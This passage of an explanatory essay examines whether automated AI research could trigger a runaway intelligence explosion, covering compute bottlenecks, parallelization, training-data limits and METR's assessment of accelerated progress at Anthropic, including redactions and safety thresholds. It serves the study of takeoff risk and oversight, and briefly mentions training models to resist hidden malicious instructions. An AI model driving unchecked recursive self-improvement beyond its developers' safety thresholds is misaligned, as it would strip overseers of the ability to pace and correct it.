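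If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, a negative ρ makes *L*^ρ shrink towards zero, so *Y* approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, then 1/ρ is −5 and the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. So even an unlimited number of researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
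| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32 times | 5.7 times |

A limit on how fast research can go would eventually end the acceleration too. Each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, so once research reaches that limit, each doubling also takes longer.

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that an explosion based on software alone would soon stall. They cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this argument one of the strongest objections to an explosion. It reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100 times the current pace. When ρ is −1, the formula is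 the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which AI can speed up half the work.

### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Economies also behave as if ρ were close to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually invent ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, though they would still have to find out which new methods work.

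The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more intelligent. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, slightly more than the 5.7 times that a ρ of −0.4 allows with an unlimited number of workers. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they suggest that 5.7 is a low ceiling.

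Forethought also argues that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only because it is needed to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers, so neither limits the other.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that a company can't run more of those without more chips. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that progress requires a constant supply of huge experiments, but it is weaker evidence about progress with fixed hardware, because the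 number of researchers and total compute both grew rapidly over those ten years.

Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe, because plentiful labour could do so much to shrink experiments and tune every part of the process. It therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute makes little difference at first but could slow progress a great deal later. Forethought very tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that software could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year on existing hardware. Its estimate of ρ depends on its judgement about the ceiling, and it accepts that a sceptic could simply insist the ceiling is low.

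### Evidence from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method uses prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more compute per employee, and the size of the increase depends on how well compute can do the work of people. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), measures this response. If the relative price of compute halves, a company with an elasticity of 1 uses twice as much compute per employee and still spends the same share of its budget on compute. A company with an elasticity of 0 uses the same amount of compute per employee as before.

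In the simpler of two versions of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu treat all research compute alike. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies increased their compute per employee more than in proportion. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so when the price of compute relative to wages halves, compute per employee rises about sixfold. By this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

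The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than the price of a calculation fell. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if research required large experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers does not help unless the company also runs more large experiments.

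The two versions differ on whether better algorithms ease the bottleneck. If experiments of a fixed size are enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so researchers can run more of them. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the number researchers can run depends on research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms raise the effective amount of both by the same factor, so the number stays the same.

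How well small experiments predict large ones also matters. A company with a third as much compute for research as for training couldn't run even one experiment at full size, but it could run about 333 at a thousandth of full size. If AI systems learned to draw equally good conclusions from experiments ten times smaller, the company could run about 3,330 on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to learn from small experiments stays constant, so their pessimistic version leaves out one of the main ways more intelligent researchers could get around the bottleneck.

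Whitfill and Wu's data has a serious weakness. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much compute on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, even though they want to measure its effect. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, however, cites research suggesting that most development compute goes to data and internal research instead of final training runs.

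The simpler version also has a problem. If it described the companies correctly, accounting for the size of their training runs should not change the result, but doing so moves the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. The size of the largest models seems to matter in a way the simpler version misses. I would not put much weight on either number, because the data cover so few companies and involve so much guesswork. We would learn more from an experiment that tested how often what works best in small runs also works best in large ones.

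### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small experiments are most misleading when an algorithm's benefit depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that much of past progress may have come from such algorithms. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed.

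The innovations the researchers tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Others they knew from published research contributed another factor of less than ten, so the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. The improvements also overlapped, so together they produced a 7.9-fold gain over an older kind of network, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

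Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help large models far more than small ones. The more important was replacing LSTMs, an older network design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. In tests, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change was training smaller networks on more data. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 compute levels, the two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

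That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model tested had only 29 million weights and frontier models have many thousands of times as many. If it holds, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms came from using the same algorithms in larger training runs, which supports Forethought's decision to lower its estimate of *r* for a world with fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew their compute was about to grow.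 With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, the newer model would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports that its algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 size, where they are 2.5 times as efficient.

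Even that difference could matter. On the logarithmic scale that determines *r*, a 2.5-fold gain is about a quarter smaller than a 3.3-fold gain. The same correction would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold, and an *r* of 1.9 to about 1.4, still well above it. The correction might be larger for published estimates that cover many years, because training runs grew far more over those years than over one. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would settle this, which they could probably do cheaply because the test uses only last year's amount of compute.

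### What Anthropic's experience adds

Recent progress at Anthropic did not depend on enormous training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated how many they took.

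Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A better algorithm can let the final training run use little compute even if finding that algorithm took thousands of experiments. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that compute serves customers, but Anthropic's researchers have clearly not been working with a fixed stock of chips. Their success shows that progress doesn't require ever larger final training runs, but not how fast progress would be without more compute for experiments.

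The ceiling rises if compute keeps growing. In the constant-elasticity formula, four times as much research compute raises a ceiling of 32 to 128. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that companies also have a reason to buy more compute when AI makes their researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast.

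People who expect a fast takeoff also think that limiting compute would slow it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean, both among the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year but not prevent it. A year is a long delay if the explosion itself is expected to take months.

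### Research that cannot all happen at once

A company with plenty of chips would still have to divide the work among its AI researchers. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling every input to research may not double its output. Doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, because the second half can do the same as the first. But two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced little more than one team would have.

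A company also can't avoid the problem by trying every possible model. If each weight in a model with ten trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and their best choices usually depend on earlier results.

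Brooks's law describes one drawback of adding people to a project. Trammell describes another problem, a limit on how many researchers can be useful at the same time. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, so better tools raise the limit. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts software that coordinates teams of AI agents among them.

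An intelligence explosion then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual calculation with *r* still applies. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and the acceleration stops.

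Trammell expects automation to produce a large, one-off increase in the number of researchers who can work together, because a company can copy an AI researcher along with everything it knows.

That increase could postpone the problem for some time. Suppose the tools can initially coordinate 16 times as many AI researchers as a company has. The number of researchers doubles every three months, while the number the tools can handle doubles every six. The researchers would reach the limit after two years, when there would be 256 times as many of them. The limit would hardly affect an explosion before then, but would slow it afterwards.

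The similarity between copies of one model could still hold them back. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. Developers may be able to train AI systems that do research to differ from one another more than people do, but today's systems differ much less. Trammell suggests measuring the whole effect by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model train faster, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Every group would need the same amount of time, so that the results reflect the limits of working in parallel rather than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

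### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

In some growth models, AI capability becomes infinite at a particular date, which appears as a vertical asymptote on the curve. Ord shows that this requires the generation time, the time each system takes to produce its successor, to fall towards zero fast enough. These models usually treat progress as continuous, but a real AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work.

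The table shows how long it takes to complete a number of generations if the first takes twelve months:

| Generations completed | Each takes half as long as the last | The *n*th takes 12/*n* months | Each takes half as long, but never less than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.3 months | 27.4 months | 23.5 months |
| 10 | just under 24 months | 35 months | 28.5 months |
| 100 | just under 24 months | 62 months | 118.5 months |
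| Unlimited | 24 months | never | never |

When each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Capability then becomes infinite even if every generation adds only the same fixed amount. In the middle column, the generation time also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total time grows without limit. If each generation takes at least one month, there can never be more than twelve in a year.

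Larger improvements cannot make up for this. Suppose every generation takes three months and squares the previous system's score on some scale. A system that starts at 10 reaches 100, then 10,000, and after a year 10¹⁶. This growth is extremely fast, but the score is still finite on any given date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. This is a strong argument against unlimited growth within a finite time, but a much weaker one against an intelligence explosion. If the minimum were one month and each generation doubled the software's efficiency, a year would bring a 4,096-fold gain, whereas recent estimates put the actual yearly gain at about sixfold. Ord also warns that research running at a steady ten times its old speed would fit a decade of progress into each year and could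 be dangerous.

It would also be hard to tell from early data which kind of growth was happening. If capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but it would still have no vertical asymptote if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the long first stage of training and later rounds of trial-and-error training.

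### Ways round a long training run

The training run is often the longest wait in developing a new model from scratch. More chips can shorten it only up to a point, because each step of training starts from the result of the previous one. To shorten it further, a company needs faster chips or better algorithms.

If better algorithms double the efficiency of a three-month training run, a company can train an equally good model in six weeks or spend the full three months on a better one. A company that always chose the better model would still take three months per generation, while one that always chose speed would produce equally able models more and more quickly. Ord discusses the case in which each AI system makes the next one faster to train, and expects the training time to stop falling at some minimum.

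Some actual improvements have been small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the time would take about 69 such improvements.

Companies could also start a new training run every month without waiting for the last one to finish. If each run took three months, they would get a new model every month, but each model would contain only ideas from before its run began, so the loop would be no shorter. On a fixed stock of chips, each of the three overlapping runs would also get only a third of the compute.

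Improvements that need no new training run avoid this delay. If an AI system finds a way to run existing models with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many AI researchers as soon as engineers install the new code. Further training of an existing model takes longer, but it can still be faster than training a new one from scratch. Research can therefore speed up a good deal between major training runs, though these quicker methods mainly draw on abilities the model already has or nearly has.

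### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects a shortage of data to slow an intelligence explosion. He told the publication Transformer that AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done, so even an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would have no data to learn it from.

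Reed imagines that every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera, describes the work aloud and answers questions when an AI system gets stuck. He thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to train on this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

The example is more convincing for chip manufacturing than for software. An intelligence explosion on existing chips would not require AI to run a chip factory. The experts on AI software already work at the companies that want to automate its development, and those companies also have years of their own code and experimental results.

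AI can make its own training data for some skills. A model can write many mathematics problems, attempt them and keep only the solutions that pass a check, and its successor can then train on those. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. This worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. Programming also suits this method.

But people have to build the tasks that AI practises on, and that can be slow. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for frontier AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions. This work requires experts in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre told Transformer that rushing would produce "slop". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, so money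 alone does not end the shortage immediately.

Davidson is more optimistic because people show that much more efficient learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, AI could practise mainly on artificial tasks and pick up a new field from only a few real examples. The comparison somewhat overstates the teenager's efficiency, because a teenager has already spent sixteen or more years learning how objects and people move. Reed also thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new approaches of this kind.

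Sceptics can also point to self-driving cars. Developers trained them in simulation, much as AlphaZero was trained, but progress took decades instead of hours because safety and other practical concerns limit how quickly a car can learn on real roads. Software research has fewer of these limits, since a failed experiment wastes compute but rarely hurts anyone.

Research judgement falls somewhere between chess and driving in how easily an AI system can practise it. The system can predict whether a new design will work and then check by training a model, but each check takes compute and time. A company that trained a thousand small models a day would collect 365,000 results a year for its AI researchers to learn from, but it would get only a handful of results from full-size runs. AI could therefore become very good at predicting the results of small experiments while having little evidence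 about which of its ideas still work in a frontier model.

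## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI systems have already improved parts of the process used to build them. Most documented gains are in small, well-defined tasks, so working out their effect on the whole process takes some arithmetic.

### AI at work on AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes variations on a program, tests them automatically and builds on those that score best. In May 2025 the company announced that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. According to a passage quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), this made a key piece of code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that.

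In a job that helps research more directly, OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 Sol model launch and monitor the training of a "speculator". This small model guesses the next few words so that the main model can check them together instead of producing them one by one. The improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%, so the same chips could run about 15% more AI agents.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more complete example of automated research. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings, and they reached 97% after 800 hours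 of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

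This probably differs so much from AlphaEvolve's 1% because the starting code was less optimized. Code that a person can speed up fourfold in a day has a lot of room for improvement, whereas Google's engineers had presumably already tuned Gemini's.

### What the companies report

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. An Anthropic securities filing from October put the share for September at over 90%. These figures don't measure how much sooner engineers get results.

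Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This estimate comes closer to measuring automation, but it relies on Claude models' ratings of Claude's role. The other 74% may include the steps that limit progress.

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real coding sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared the answers with the human's choice. It preferred the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and the answer from Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, in 64%. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so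 people would do better in a fair sample, and the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

OpenAI's data on how its own researchers use AI looks less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with projections from test scores, which suggest that by September the best models could do 27-hour tasks with 80% reliability. By Naam's ratios, the equivalent for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. A low success rate does not always mean a weak model, because real requests are often vague and some may be impossible, but vague requests are a large part of research.

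Employees' own estimates are much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even the fourfold productivity gain estimated earlier is very unlikely. Taken literally, a gain of that size means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

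One reason for doubt is that people can speed up their work more than they increase its value. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value.

Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

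### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated the real gain by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, productivity then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

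That answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work:

| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well (elasticity of 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

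If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time writing it, so they must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so they need a much smaller speed-up per hour.

The calculation assumes that new code is as useful as old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI makes Anthropic's code longer by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about 2.

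People also use AI to make things they wouldn't have bothered to make by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa suspects that some write more code because it has become fun. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

Research also needs compute, which AI coding does not add. Under Greenblatt's equation for labour and compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5.

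According to Anthropic's October filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's formula, that would be an uplift of about 6.7, enough to make research nearly three times as fast. If the two code figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, while no published measure of model capability shows a similar jump.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

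A more direct measure of progress is how quickly the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to track this.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

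Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

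The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR says most of these methods fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its competitors do. METR could not determine which explanation was right, and only the first gives a reason to prefer the lower figure.

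A trend can also appear to speed up when one group overtakes another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even without either company growing faster than before.

AECI scores could also jump when a company moves to a larger kind of model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after, but he thinks the scores of the newer unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

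### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, though this is a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

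If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in the speed of progress from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

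AI at Anthropic still contributes mostly by helping human researchers. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace takes a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

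1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they are equally important, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
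3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the pace takes a still larger uplift, which Cotra puts at perhaps tenfold.

This is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, but the match is not strong evidence that either figure is right. The calculation starts from a pace that METR knows only roughly, and squaring it magnifies any error. Starting from 1.4 instead of 2 gives an uplift of about two to four before the last step.

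### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to avoid giving away secrets that would help competitors move faster. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

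The missing material on bottlenecks matters most for the dispute over runaway improvement. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But readers cannot check how METR looked for them, or whether it found weaker ones.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said other laboratories could use the details to go faster. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold the evidence while saying that AI will soon double its pace of progress. Both points have some force, because competitors would want a method that speeds up AI research, but without the evidence outsiders have to take METR's word for its central conclusion.

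METR is not fully independent, and it disclosed several reasons for caution. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR could also lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

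On the other hand, Mowshowitz says that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their conclusion deserves more trust because the private evidence changed their minds than it would if the evidence had confirmed what they expected.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it if the company sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

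In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

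In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the autumn Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. The public evidence does not settle this. The threshold is near the middle of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the acceleration look larger. The policy also refers to capabilities overall, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

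### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI makes research much faster, public discoveries should also speed up. In August 2026 METR looked for such a speed-up in security, mathematics and algorithms. It used AI agents to collect and analyse the data and warned that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in part of 2026 |
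|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by late June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August |

METR could trace at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws to AI, but only 26 of Microsoft's show any sign of AI involvement. The counts also overstate the rise in serious flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10%. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so the second figure could still rise to match the first.

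METR thought AI had probably sped up mathematics, but found the effect hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers, like the number of lines of code, is a poor measure of value. By August, AI had helped solve only three problems from the well-known lists that METR checked, and one of those only partly. The evidence has become much stronger since then, as OpenAI's AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

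METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public records of progress in algorithms, the area that matters most for self-improvement. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small share of that.

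One of the seven records has since fallen sharply. It is the exponent that describes how steeply the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's later method brought it close to the proved minimum of 2.25, but only for very large tables, so this does not show that practical algorithms have started to improve faster.

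METR considered several explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on using AI to search for security flaws. AI may also be better suited to some problems, and some fields keep better records.

Secrecy is another possible explanation, since companies have an incentive to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier models. The public contests are weak evidence of progress inside the companies if secrecy is the main explanation. But if the main explanation is that AI is weaker at improving algorithms that experts have tuned for years, the companies will also struggle to improve such algorithms with AI.

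### One-off or runaway

A doubled pace does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast and the pace has settled, the feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model has a strength of about 0.4, well below the threshold of 1. But if the loop's strength were rising quickly or had already passed 1, progress could also be 1.6 times as fast now and become much faster later.

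The table shows three courses that would look alike after one year, because the score rises by 29 points in the first year of each. METR's trend since October 2025 is a gain of about 29 points a year on the AECI, so the earlier pace was about 15.

| Half-year after October 2025 | One jump, then the old pace | A lasting faster pace | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21.5 points | 14.5 points | 12 points |
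| Second | 7.5 points | 14.5 points | 17 points |
| Third | 7.5 points | 14.5 points | 24 points |
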